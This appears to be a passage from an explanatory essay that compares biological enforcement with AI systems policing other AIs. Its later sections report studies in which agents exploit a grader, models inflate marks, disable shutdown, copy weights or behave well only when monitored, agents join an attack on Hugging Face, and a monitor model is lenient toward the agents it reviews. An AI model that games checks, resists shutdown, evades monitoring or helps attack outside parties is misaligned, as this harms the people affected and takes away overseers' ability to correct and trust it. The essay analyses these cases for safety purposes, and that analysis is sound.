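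In *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues tested whether the plant penalises such strains. A bad strain might reproduce less than a good one even without a penalty, so they took a strain that normally cooperates and stopped it from cooperating by replacing the air around it with a mixture of argon and oxygen. This cut nitrogen fixation to 1% of normal, according to UC Davis' *Cooperation is a No-brainer for Symbiotic Bacteria*. They ran the test on whole plants, on root systems divided between the two atmospheres, and on single nodules.

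Rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. The divided roots are especially informative because the same plant supported the same strain on both sides, and only the supply of nitrogen differed. Measurements suggested that the plant may have reduced the oxygen supply to the unproductive nodules. The effect may not be universal, because other researchers who used two soybean varieties and a mutant strain that could not fix nitrogen found no difference in the number of living rhizobia.

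Where the penalty does occur, the plant benefits because its resources go to the nodules that feed it. The cooperative rhizobia also benefit, since their competitors do worse, but this is a side effect.

### Cleaner fish that punish their partners

The cleaner fish *Labroides dimidiatus* eats parasites off larger reef fish, known as its clients. It prefers the clients' mucus, but eating that counts as cheating. Ratnieks and Wenseleers describe three ways clients enforce good service: they avoid cleaners they have seen cheating, switch to other cleaners, and chase cleaners that bite them. Cleaners are less likely to eat mucus after being chased.

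Cleaners also punish each other. A male and a female often clean a client together, and if the female bites and the client leaves, the larger male may chase her. This is closer to the task of an AI enforcer than most biological examples, because the male punishes one of his own kind for injuring the client.

*Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish* (Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, 2010) examined who gains from third-party punishment. The experimenters trained eight male-female pairs of cleaner fish to feed from acrylic plates that stood in for clients. Each plate held fish flake and prawn, and cleaners prefer prawn. If a fish ate prawn, the experimenters took the plate away at once, just as a bitten client would leave. Males chased females more often when the female had caused the plate's removal (p = 0.036). When the plate returned 60 seconds later, females that had been chased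 were less likely to eat prawn (p = 0.03), and the males ate more than they had the first time (p = 0.02). Neither change occurred when a partition prevented the chase.

The experiment used only eight pairs, and plates instead of client fish, but the partition makes it fairly clear that the chase itself changed the female's behaviour. The chase also increased the male's own meal. Raihani says in *Reluctant hero* (2010) that the males are "not really sticking up for the clients". The male's interest coincides with the client's because the client can leave and take his food with it. If clients could not leave, the male would lose much less when a female cheated, and he would have little reason to punish her.

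Enforcement therefore does not need kinship. Ratnieks and Wenseleers draw the same conclusion from a wider range of cases. Insect enforcers usually benefit through their relatives, but enforcers in vertebrate societies and in partnerships between species usually benefit directly, so punishment can evolve even among unrelated individuals.

A direct gain also determines whom the enforcer acts against, which can harm the rest of the group. In meerkats, a pregnant dominant female attacks subordinates that are pregnant at the same time and temporarily drives them out of the group, which usually makes them abort. Ratnieks and Wenseleers count this as enforcement too, although it appears mainly to help the dominant female's own young. An AI enforcer with something to gain would be safe for people only to the extent that it gained by protecting them.

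### Guard dogs

Livestock-guarding dogs, such as the Great Pyrenees and the Maremma, live among sheep or goats and keep predators away, mostly by barking and standing in their path. The dog is not related to the animals it protects and, unlike the soybean and the cleaner fish, gets nothing directly from them. Its food comes from the farmer.

The dog guards because of how people have bred and reared it. Over many generations, farmers bred from dogs that guarded well and got rid of those that chased or bit the flock. They also usually place a puppy among the sheep at a few weeks old so that it becomes attached to them. The farmer links the dog to the sheep, as kinship links the bees in a hive. Sheep that survive bring in money, some of which feeds the dog, and a dog that loses few sheep is more likely to have pups.

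This link works across generations. The dog does not guard in order to breed, and it would probably go on guarding for years if the farmer stopped paying attention. But if breeders stopped choosing good guards, the behaviour would probably fade from the breed, much as it does in the model at zero relatedness.

This is the most encouraging of the three cases for AI enforcers, because it shows that people can produce an enforcer that protects a third party unrelated to it. The position of the sheep is less encouraging, because they have no say in the arrangement and the farmer keeps wolves away from them in order to sell their wool, milk and lambs. People who rely on AI enforcers would need the farmer's control over the arrangement as well as the protection the sheep receive.

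### A stake that people control

The guard dog suggests a way to replace kinship in the model. Suppose that people decide which AI enforcers to copy, and that they base the decision partly on how well each one protects them. Let s be the enforcer's stake. It is 0 if protection makes no difference to copying, and 1 if an enforcer's copying rises and falls in full proportion to how well the protected people fare. With s in place of r, policing pays when

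sz > c(1 − z)

This version is an illustration made for the comparison with AI, not one of Frank's results. Here z is the level of harm that AI systems would do if nothing policed them. In Frank's model, relatedness lowers z because relatives restrain themselves. An enforcer's stake doesn't restrain the AI systems it polices, so the illustration takes z as given.

If z = 0.75 and c = 0.1, the enforcer loses 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 by policing. With a stake of 0.2, it gains 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, six times what it loses. Any stake above about 0.03 would be enough to offset the loss. If the enforcer instead lost a fixed 0.1 however badly people fared, the stake would have to exceed about 0.13, which is still modest.

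The stake has to be larger where there is less harm to prevent:

| Harm without policing (z) | Return at s = 0.2 | Cost at c = 0.1 | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.025 | more than 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | more than 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.075 | more than 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | more than 0.90 |

A weak link between protection and copying could therefore be enough to sustain enforcers in a dangerous environment but not in a fairly safe one, where people benefit less from the resources they put into policing.

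The scheme also depends on people judging protection correctly. Suppose they mostly reward something else, such as reassuring reports, so that the link between protection and reward is only a tenth as strong as intended. The stake then falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and at z = 0.75 the return falls to 0.015, below the cost of 0.025. Real policing declines, and enforcers that produce reassuring reports become more common. A farmer can count the sheep in the morning, but a month without reported incidents may mean that an AI enforcer stopped every attack or that it noticed none. Protection against rare disasters is even harder to judge, because an enforcer that ignores them may look as good as any other for years.

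People must also be able to decline to copy an enforcer, because its stake in their welfare depends on that power. If it can copy itself, or if its owners depend on it too heavily to replace it, s falls towards zero and the original problem returns. An enforcer can also have a stake in the wrong people's welfare. A company that chooses enforcers for how well they protect it gives them a stake in its own welfare, which may differ from that of its customers or the public.

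### Linking human and AI reproduction

A tighter bond would allow an AI system to be copied only if its human partner also reproduced. This would work like the fair cell division Frank describes, in which a chromosome can do better only if the whole organism does. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has considered how the reproduction of people and AI systems might become linked in a similar way. He does not propose this as a safety measure, and he gives several warnings.

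In an evolutionary transition in individuality, things that once reproduced separately become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. The cells of animals and plants come from one such transition, when one microbe began living inside another. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside conditions, which he calls scaffolding, can start a transition before the partners have evolved any way of reproducing together.

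An experiment with bacteria illustrates the idea. Researchers filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two strains, one red and one green, so a balanced community looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from samples of each of the rest. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains persisted.

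The people choosing the communities thus overcame the green strain's advantage within each one. This supports the idea that selection from outside can hold partners together, but the random trials show what happens when nobody selects for the partnership. Rainey expects that under continued selection the strains would evolve interactions that kept them balanced without outside help. Mathematical models support this, but the experiment did not show it.

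For people, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and every child to receive one with algorithms copied from those of its parents. Pairings of person and device would then vary between families, pass to children, and differ in how many descendants they left, so natural selection could act on each pair as a unit. Rainey expects people would become increasingly dependent on their devices, until the law was no longer needed to keep the two together. His main worry in 2023 was that states, or religious and political groups, would interfere with what parents pass on to bias behaviour towards their own goals.

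Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes two other possibilities alongside this scheme. In one, AI systems do not reproduce but persist as infrastructure that affects which people thrive. In the other, AI systems form their own evolving lineages and enter partnerships with people, as microbes do with their hosts. Rainey notes that the interests of such lineages could diverge from human interests, and that policing, sanctions or partner choice might be needed to keep them aligned. Such partnerships would therefore create a need for enforcers as well as a way to motivate them.

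Even a complete merger would not guarantee that people stayed in charge. In every known transition, Rainey argues, the parts lost autonomy as the whole became an individual. Cells in an animal's body, for instance, can no longer reproduce freely. The partners may also end up in very unequal positions. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, including the mitochondrion. The other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Selection on a human–AI unit would not depend on which partner had created the other, and people could end up essential but subordinate, like the mitochondrion.

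Rainey thinks something similar could happen in businesses without any change to human reproduction. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system into a new setting, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like the first. Competition would then favour combinations of business and AI that copied themselves reliably, and people would keep their jobs to the extent that they followed the system's routines.

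Rainey calls his analysis of human–AI relations speculative, and using shared reproduction to motivate enforcers would be difficult in practice. Human generations last decades, and developers could replace an enforcer's software many times between one birth and the next. Most of the selection on enforcers would happen in those intervals and would not depend on human births.

A more basic difficulty is that shared reproduction would give an enforcer a stake in how many descendants people leave, which is only a small part of what they want from protection. Mitochondria have left a great many descendants, but they can no longer live outside the cell. An enforcer selected this way could similarly come to restrict people's choices if that led to more surviving children.

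## Will AI enforcers act against other AIs?

An AI enforcer has no kinship with the people it protects, but it may be closely related to the AI it polices. If a company uses one model for most of its work, its monitoring system and the agents it monitors may be copies of each other. This kinship could give the enforcer a reason not to act, whereas in a hive kinship gives workers a reason to police. Whether it does depends on what "kinship" means for software, and the evidence from AI systems in 2026 is mixed.

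### Kinship with the target

Hamilton's rule gives a rough idea of how kinship with the target would matter under selection. Suppose policing benefits the protected party by B, harms the target by D and costs the enforcer C. If rₚ is the enforcer's relatedness to the protected party and rₜ its relatedness to the target, kin selection favours policing when

rₚB > rₜD + C

This is an illustration for the comparison with AI, and the values differ sharply between living enforcers and AI enforcers:

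| Enforcer | Target | rₜ | Protected party | rₚ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee worker (ten fathers) | Another worker's son | 0.15 | The queen's sons | 0.25 |
| Immune cell | Tumour cell in the same body | about 1 | The rest of the body | about 1 |
| AI enforcer | A copy of itself | 1 | People | 0 |

A worker bee gains from policing because each nephew she eats makes room for a closer relative. An immune cell gains from killing a tumour cell, even though the two are almost clones, because the whole body has far more to lose than one tumour cell. Close kinship with the target therefore doesn't rule out policing. An AI enforcer is as closely related to its target as the immune cell is, but it is unrelated to those it protects, so it never gains from policing.

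That is the worst case, and it matters only if selection acts on enforcers. Even then, D may be tiny. Stopping one running copy of a model does not make the model rarer, because its developer can start another from the same file. D becomes large if the enforcer's report leads the developer to withdraw the model, because the enforcer is then withdrawn too. An enforcer that exposes a serious fault in its own copy also exposes a fault in itself, whereas a bee that eats a nestmate's egg does not cast doubt on herself.

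### Shared weights, shared training and shared goals

Two AI systems share weights when they run on the same set of learned numbers, which determine how a model responds to its input. Such systems are the closest software equivalent of clones, but sharing weights gives neither a reason to be lenient toward the other. A chess program that plays against itself tries to win on both sides. A copy's behavior depends on its instructions and the input it has received, so one copy can attack a network while another defends it.

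Systems share training when developers train them on much of the same text, by similar methods, or on one another's output. Models from rival companies can be related in this looser way. Like shared weights, shared training gives an enforcer no motive to spare a target, but it makes the two more likely to make the same mistakes. Whatever in a situation leads the target to treat a harmful act as acceptable may also mislead the enforcer.

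An AI enforcer has a motive to spare similar AIs only if its goals include favouring them. Such a goal could come from selection, from training that rewards agents for helping each other, or from human writing, in which people often stand by their friends. Sharing weights with another AI does not create this goal, and an enforcer can have it without shared weights.

An enforcer that lets off a copy of itself may be loyal to the copy or may have seen nothing wrong, and the two can look alike from outside. They need different remedies. Choosing an enforcer from another developer should reduce shared mistakes, but it would do little about a tendency to side with AI systems in general.

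### Cheats and objectors at Google DeepMind

In September 2026, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind described an experiment in which some copies of an AI model acted against others. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, the researchers set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematical problems, from simple exercises to open conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately, and read a shared library to which the platform added every accepted proof. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that cheats would receive no credit. The technology news site tbreak reports that all 100 agents had the same weights and core instructions, with randomly assigned mathematical personas.

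In about an hour, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them found a flaw in the automated grader that let it pass off unproved statements as proved. Its submissions went into the library, where other agents found the trick and copied it. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine agents used the cheat freely, and five refused at first but then gave in. Another 24 objected by warning other agents, filing reports, staging boycotts or suggesting repairs to the grader. The other 62 never noticed the cheat, and many were still working on honest proofs when the problems ran out. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, 37% used it and 63% objected, even though the agents they acted against were copies of themselves with the same weights.

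Their objections had no effect. The agents sent complaints through a feedback channel that they believed reached the organisers, but according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, nobody read them until the run was over. The agents also had no way to remove a false proof, dispute a claim or penalise a cheat. They were like honeybee workers that could recognise eggs laid by other workers but couldn't eat them. Paglieri and colleagues blame the institutions around the agents for this failure, and propose graduated sanctions and ways to settle disputes.

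The setting was partly natural, because the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not planted the flaw. But they had presented the task as a scientific conference, and some of the objectors sounded like indignant academics. One agent called the conference a sham, and another guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems as a test. Role-play may explain part of the objectors' behaviour, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

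Task pressure and imitation explain why five agents switched to cheating better than loyalty does. The five saw false proofs enter the library without any penalty, and one concluded that the warning was a bluff. The platform also locked each problem to the first agent that submitted a proof, so an agent could spend a long time on an honest proof and lose the credit to one that cheated.

The same rule gave the objectors a stake in stopping the cheating, because each false proof removed a problem from the pool. An honest agent that opposed cheating was also protecting its own chance of credit, much as the male cleaner fish protects his meal. The case is weaker evidence that AI systems would act on behalf of people, because much of the damage fell on other agents. The objectors also wanted mild penalties. They asked the organisers to strip credit from the cheats and reopen the problems, and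 none of them had to shut down a copy.

### Models that protected other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) at Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied the harsher sanction, shutdown. They gave eight models office tasks that, if done properly, would lead to another AI agent being shut down. This is close to an enforcer's work, which involves judging another system by a rule and accepting the consequences.

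In one task, the model marked 20 answers from another agent. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold, and honest marking put this agent below it. In another task, the model cleared files from a server that held the other agent's weights. Nobody told the models to protect the other agent, but all eight models sometimes did. They inflated marks, disabled the shutdown mechanism, followed the rules only when they expected monitoring, or copied the weights to another server. The highest rates of such behavior reached 99%.

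The setting was contrived. The supplement to the same team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the standard arrangement. The models worked for a fictional company, and the other agent normally belonged to the same model family. Each model read a record of 47 rounds of trust games it had supposedly played with the other agent over four weeks. The record gave the other agent a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Models protected even agents the record described as uncooperative, but they protected cooperative ones more.

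Role-play is a plausible explanation, because few real monitoring systems would hold a record like this and a story about a trusted partner facing shutdown almost invites a loyal ending. In the follow-up, the team moved the server tasks into ordinary coding tools, with real servers and a dummy file in place of the weights. In 16 runs, agents inspected the file closely enough to find that it was almost entirely zeros, but the team saw no major change in their behaviour. This fits role-play slightly better than loyalty, although 16 runs are too few to settle the question. An agent that wanted to save its partner should have lost interest once it found no weights in the file, while one that was playing a part could have carried on.

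Task pressure is a less likely cause. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that traced earlier findings of AI scheming to prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without that language, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, replied that her team's prompts did not include such language. The standard prompt did tell models that they needed no permission and should keep working until they had nothing left to do, which may have encouraged them to act independently. But the assigned task was to mark honestly, so pressure to complete it should have made models less likely to protect the other agent.

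Task pressure is a more plausible explanation when a model resists its own shutdown than when it inflates another agent's marks, because inflating the marks doesn't help it finish a task. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a simple task.

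Ordinary caution could explain some of the copying between servers, but it doesn't explain the inflated marks. The instructions in the file-deletion task required the model to clear the disk but did not forbid it to move files first, and a careful employee might also hesitate to destroy something irreplaceable.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* tested favouritism more directly. It repeated part of the study with five of the models and found the same trend in most scenarios, with more protection for more cooperative partners. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. It then replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between the protection given to the human and to the AI agent.

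With about 50 runs in each condition, the replicators could have missed a small difference, but the result is evidence against a strong loyalty to AI systems in particular. The models seem to be more lenient toward any colleague with whom they have a good working relationship. They may have learned this from human writing, though the replicators do not claim to know the cause.

The models often noticed that they were breaking the rules, so a shared blind spot can't explain much of this leniency. The replicators had another model classify Kimi K2.5's written reasoning. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, it had noticed a conflict with its instructions and offered a justification.

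Leniency toward everyone is still a failure in an enforcer, but it may be easier to prevent than loyalty to AI systems. If the leniency depends on a history of cooperation, developers could withhold that history, or rotate enforcers as companies rotate auditors, so that none builds a relationship with its targets. Open refusal is also less dangerous than sabotage because people can see that the enforcer has not acted. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, for example, sometimes declined the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical.

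Further training may only change the form of the leniency. The replicators tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of the training that follows its initial learning from text. The summed rate of misbehaviour hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. But between the first and last stages, copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0. If larger models did the same, a developer who removed the conspicuous misbehaviour could end up with an enforcer that was lenient mainly when it was not monitored.

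### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI intended them to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

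The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand still joined in. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, according to a case quoted in a reader's comment on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part in the message board. Those that found it usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on the board were the ones most likely to go along with an attack. These figures therefore do not mean that nine in ten AI agents would join one. OpenAI had also not given any agent the job of policing the others.

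Nobody designed the setting to test loyalty, and the victim was a real company. The attack began because an estimated 30–40% of the test's tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the agents were looking for information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scoring system. Imitation probably helped the attack spread, since newcomers found a large project already under way and received assignments that they may have treated as instructions. One researcher also told the investigators that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents.

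Something like favouritism also played a part. Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help "peers". Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others pressed agents to volunteer if they had little time left. But one agent dropped a risky experiment when it judged that the danger to its own task outweighed the benefit. The agents gave themselves names and team roles, so role-play is harder to rule out here than in an ordinary computer break-in, but it explains little of their persistence with real technical obstacles.

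The agents also policed one another. They placed holds on shared files, vetoed one another's plans and, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, began signing important messages cryptographically. The system was patchy, and one agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. But where it worked, it protected the agents' joint project from disruption by other agents. It kept order among AI systems at the expense of people, which is the danger of an AI immune system with no tie to human interests.

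At Google DeepMind, 63% of the agents that knew about the cheating objected, while at OpenAI nearly all the established users of the message board joined the attack. Copies of a single model made up all of the first group and most of the second, so shared weights alone can't explain the difference. It more likely depends on whom the cheating hurt. At DeepMind, each false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. At OpenAI, a working cheat would have helped many agents and taken nothing from the others. Both groups behaved as biologists would expect of enforcers with their own stake in the outcome, opposing cheating when it hurt them but supporting it when it helped.

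The comparison is loose because the two groups also differed in their models, instructions and tasks. Paglieri and colleagues emphasise that the DeepMind agents, unlike the other group, had open channels where honest agents could see the fraud and organise against it.

Both cases give developers a reason to test enforcers in groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group of agents may lack the safety properties its members have individually. The five agents at DeepMind that changed course after refusing would have passed a test that ended with their first refusal.

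### Shared blind spots

In the Hugging Face investigation, AI systems also had to judge related systems. The investigators had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the agents under investigation ran on the same model, and the others ran on a model from the same developer.

Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second Sol agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent in the transcript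 had approval from others on the message board.

This looks more like a blind spot than favouritism. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, although they could not rule it out. Sol also made mistakes that helped nobody, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. Investigators could test for favouritism more fairly by giving the same transcripts to another developer's model and giving Sol comparable records of human misconduct. Wijk and colleagues think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have read so much material in the time available.

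The second Sol agent was a poor check on the first, and simple arithmetic shows how much shared mistakes can weaken such checks. Suppose each enforcer misses 10% of harmful acts. If three enforcers make mistakes independently, all three miss the same act only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, together they still miss 10%. If half of each enforcer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, the group will miss at least 5% however many enforcers it has, which is 50 times the rate for three independent ones. Running more copies therefore increases the number of enforcers much more than it improves their ability to catch harmful acts.

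Tasmanian devils have a similar weakness, because their immune genes are apparently too alike to stop their contagious tumour. Close kinship protects the tumour (the cheater) without giving the immune system (the enforcer) any motive to spare it.

Using models from different developers should help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and models that learned from much of the same text may make many of the same mistakes. Copies of one model can also miss different things. At DeepMind, 24 agents noticed the cheating and objected, while 62 with the same weights never noticed it, largely because they were busy with other proofs. Developers could get some variety by giving copies different jobs and information. That would help with harmful acts that some copies never see, but not with acts that every copy sees and misjudges.

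## What changes when enforcers are designed rather than evolved?

An enforcer's blind spots depend on what shaped it. Natural selection shaped the worker bee and the immune cell, while developers shape an AI enforcer, mostly by training it, and each process provides something the other lacks.

### What natural selection provides

A honeybee worker that eats another worker's egg has inherited a habit that was, on balance, effective against the laying workers her ancestors lived with. Nobody had to predict how those workers would behave or check that egg-eating would stop them, because natural selection tested the habit against real cheaters and continues to do so.

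Natural selection also has no intentions, so an evolved enforcer can't fail to do what it was meant to do. Saxon wasp workers apparently can't tell how many fathers their nest has, so they can't police in the way that would best suit their genes, but no designer intended them to. People who build an enforcer do intend it to do something in particular, and it may do something else.

Natural selection adapts enforcers only to past conditions, so it can't prepare them for a cheater that doesn't exist yet. The worker bees that wrongly killed so many queen-laid eggs after experimenters moved them faced a situation that no ancestral bee had, and fruit flies could not silence the P element until after it had begun to spread.

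Evolved enforcers also don't act for the sake of outsiders. Worker bees that eat other workers' eggs do nothing for neighboring hives, and a male cleaner fish defends a client only because his own meal depends on it.

### What a developer can add

A developer can choose from the start whom the enforcer will protect. Farmers did this with guard dogs, but breeding them took many generations, and the sheep had to be worth money. In principle, a company can train an enforcer to protect people who have nothing to offer it. As long as the developer copies the trained system unchanged, selection can't gradually remove its policing behavior, even if the enforcer gains nothing from policing.

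The developer can also stage frauds and break-ins to see how the enforcer responds before anyone relies on it. A bee colony has no way to test its policing in advance. If a test or an accident exposes a fault, the developer can correct one file and replace every running copy, whereas the butterfly's defence against *Wolbachia* had to spread from parents to offspring. But a mistaken update also reaches every copy at once, while a harmful mutation begins in a single animal.

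### Two enforcers with the same test results

Developers design AI systems only in a loose sense. An engineer who designs a lock decides what each part does, whereas developers of an AI enforcer adjust a huge set of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, then choose among the resulting versions, again largely by how they behave. The enforcer ends up with whatever disposition produced the good scores, and more than one disposition can produce them.

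Suppose a company wants an enforcer to police the AI agents that pay its customers' bills. Training could produce either of these:

- Enforcer A blocks payments that cheat a customer.
- Enforcer B blocks payments that a reviewer would object to on seeing them.

The company's reviewers wrote and marked the tests, so every dishonest payment in them is one that a reviewer would object to. A and B give identical answers in all 10,000 cases. After release, an agent takes £1,000 from a customer by adding £2 to each of 500 bills. A stops it, but B lets every payment through because no reviewer would object to any one of them. B fails because it learned what the marking rewarded, which was almost what the company wanted, not because it is disloyal or deceptive.

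A tester who had thought of this trick could have planted it and told the two apart. Running more tests of the usual kind helps much less. If an enforcer fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance that it passes all n randomly chosen tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so 10,000 clean tests rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. At a million payments a day, that still allows about 300 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean tests with the same mix of cases as real use, which nobody can promise when cheaters invent new methods.

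The calculation also assumes that the enforcer behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Some models in the Berkeley shutdown experiments followed the rules only when they expected monitoring. If an enforcer can recognise tests and behaves differently in them, no number of recognisable tests will show how it behaves at other times.

### Boudry and Friederich on domestication

Animal breeders also chose animals by their outward behaviour, and they produced reliable guard dogs. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, is the closest study of whether AI developers are in the same position. It responds to Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI systems.

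Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet these conditions, but point out that the conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dog breeding meets them too. Selfishness is common in wild animals because an animal that preserves itself and gathers resources usually leaves more offspring. A breeder can reverse this by killing dogs that attack people or preventing them from breeding. Both processes could be called natural selection, but they produce very different animals. They argue that Hendrycks shows AI development meets the minimal definition, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

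Boudry and Friederich's test for domestication is whether humans control reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems have so far been domesticated by this test, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. An animal population that regains control of its own reproduction becomes feral, and so would AI systems that copied themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous.

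The distinction is sound, and the facts about dogs are not in dispute. But the forecast that people will keep selecting for obedience while companies compete is a judgement. Boudry and Friederich support it by citing aviation and nuclear power, two competitive industries that became safer because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Plane crashes are public, however. Customers can't punish a supplier for frauds that nobody noticed, so competition will make enforcers safer only to the extent that buyers can tell good ones from bad ones.

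Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because an army could breed AI systems to kill while keeping full control of their reproduction. They also accept that AI systems are much more opaque than aircraft or reactors, but reply that opacity was normal for breeders, who knew nothing of the molecules behind inheritance. As a result, breeding sometimes went wrong, as when some potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. A potato that tastes right but poisons people is a fair biological counterpart to enforcer B.

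Boudry and Friederich discuss one way breeding could fail outright. An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness to pass. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the argument assumes what it sets out to explain. For the deception to count as Darwinian, selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't help much with AI enforcers, because Enforcer B fails without being selfish and a single round of training can install its fault.

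### Müller, Steels and Szathmáry on breeding AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a more worried account, *Evolvable AI*, in *PNAS*. Its abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, which correspond to breeding and open selection respectively.

They claim that under open selection, self-copying systems reliably develop cheating, parasitism and deception, even when the systems are very simple. Experiments support this. In Tierra, one of their examples, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appear among them, followed by parasites of the parasites. Boudry discusses Tierra in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and accepts this evidence. But Tierra ran in a sealed environment, so it shows what open selection does once it starts,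 not how likely it is to start among commercial AI systems.

The more important claim for designed enforcers is that breeding itself can go wrong, as *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains. Breeders of animals and plants selected for traits that did not affect the breeders' control over reproduction. For example, a cow that gives more milk is no harder to keep in a field. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping their control. This is especially awkward for AI enforcers, because people want them to be good at spotting concealment, and much of the knowledge they need for that would also help them conceal things.

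Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This shows that ability in one field doesn't bring a desire for control. It is weaker evidence about enforcers, because a chess program can affect only the board, while an enforcer may be able to read messages, block other systems and write the reports people use to judge it. Neither side offers measurements of how controllability changes as AI systems become more capable, so both are extrapolating.

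Müller and his colleagues also disagree with Boudry about what counts as breeding. They think some current research is moving towards open selection, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This system picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. Boudry objects that this is still breeding, because people chose the tasks and success on them largely decides which agents are used to produce new ones. He seems right, but the system selects agents by test score and people pay little attention to each generation, so it would be a quick way to produce agents like enforcer B.

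Müller and his colleagues argue that when anyone can download and alter a model, so many people do the selecting that the process resembles ecology more than husbandry. A company may select for docility, but social media platforms may then select the same systems for holding users' attention or getting past filters. Boudry replies that many breeders with different tastes are still breeders, as they were for medieval crops and dogs, and that any harm comes from what those people want, not from blind evolution. His point about causes is fair, but it does little to reassure the people an enforcer is supposed to protect. When a business chooses a lax enforcer to save money, its customers lose their protection even though a person made every choice.

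### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry then condensed his argument into a letter to *PNAS*, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argued that the April article overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can fail even while people control it. They wrote that as AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them "phenotypically", meaning by outward behaviour, and that this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. They added that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

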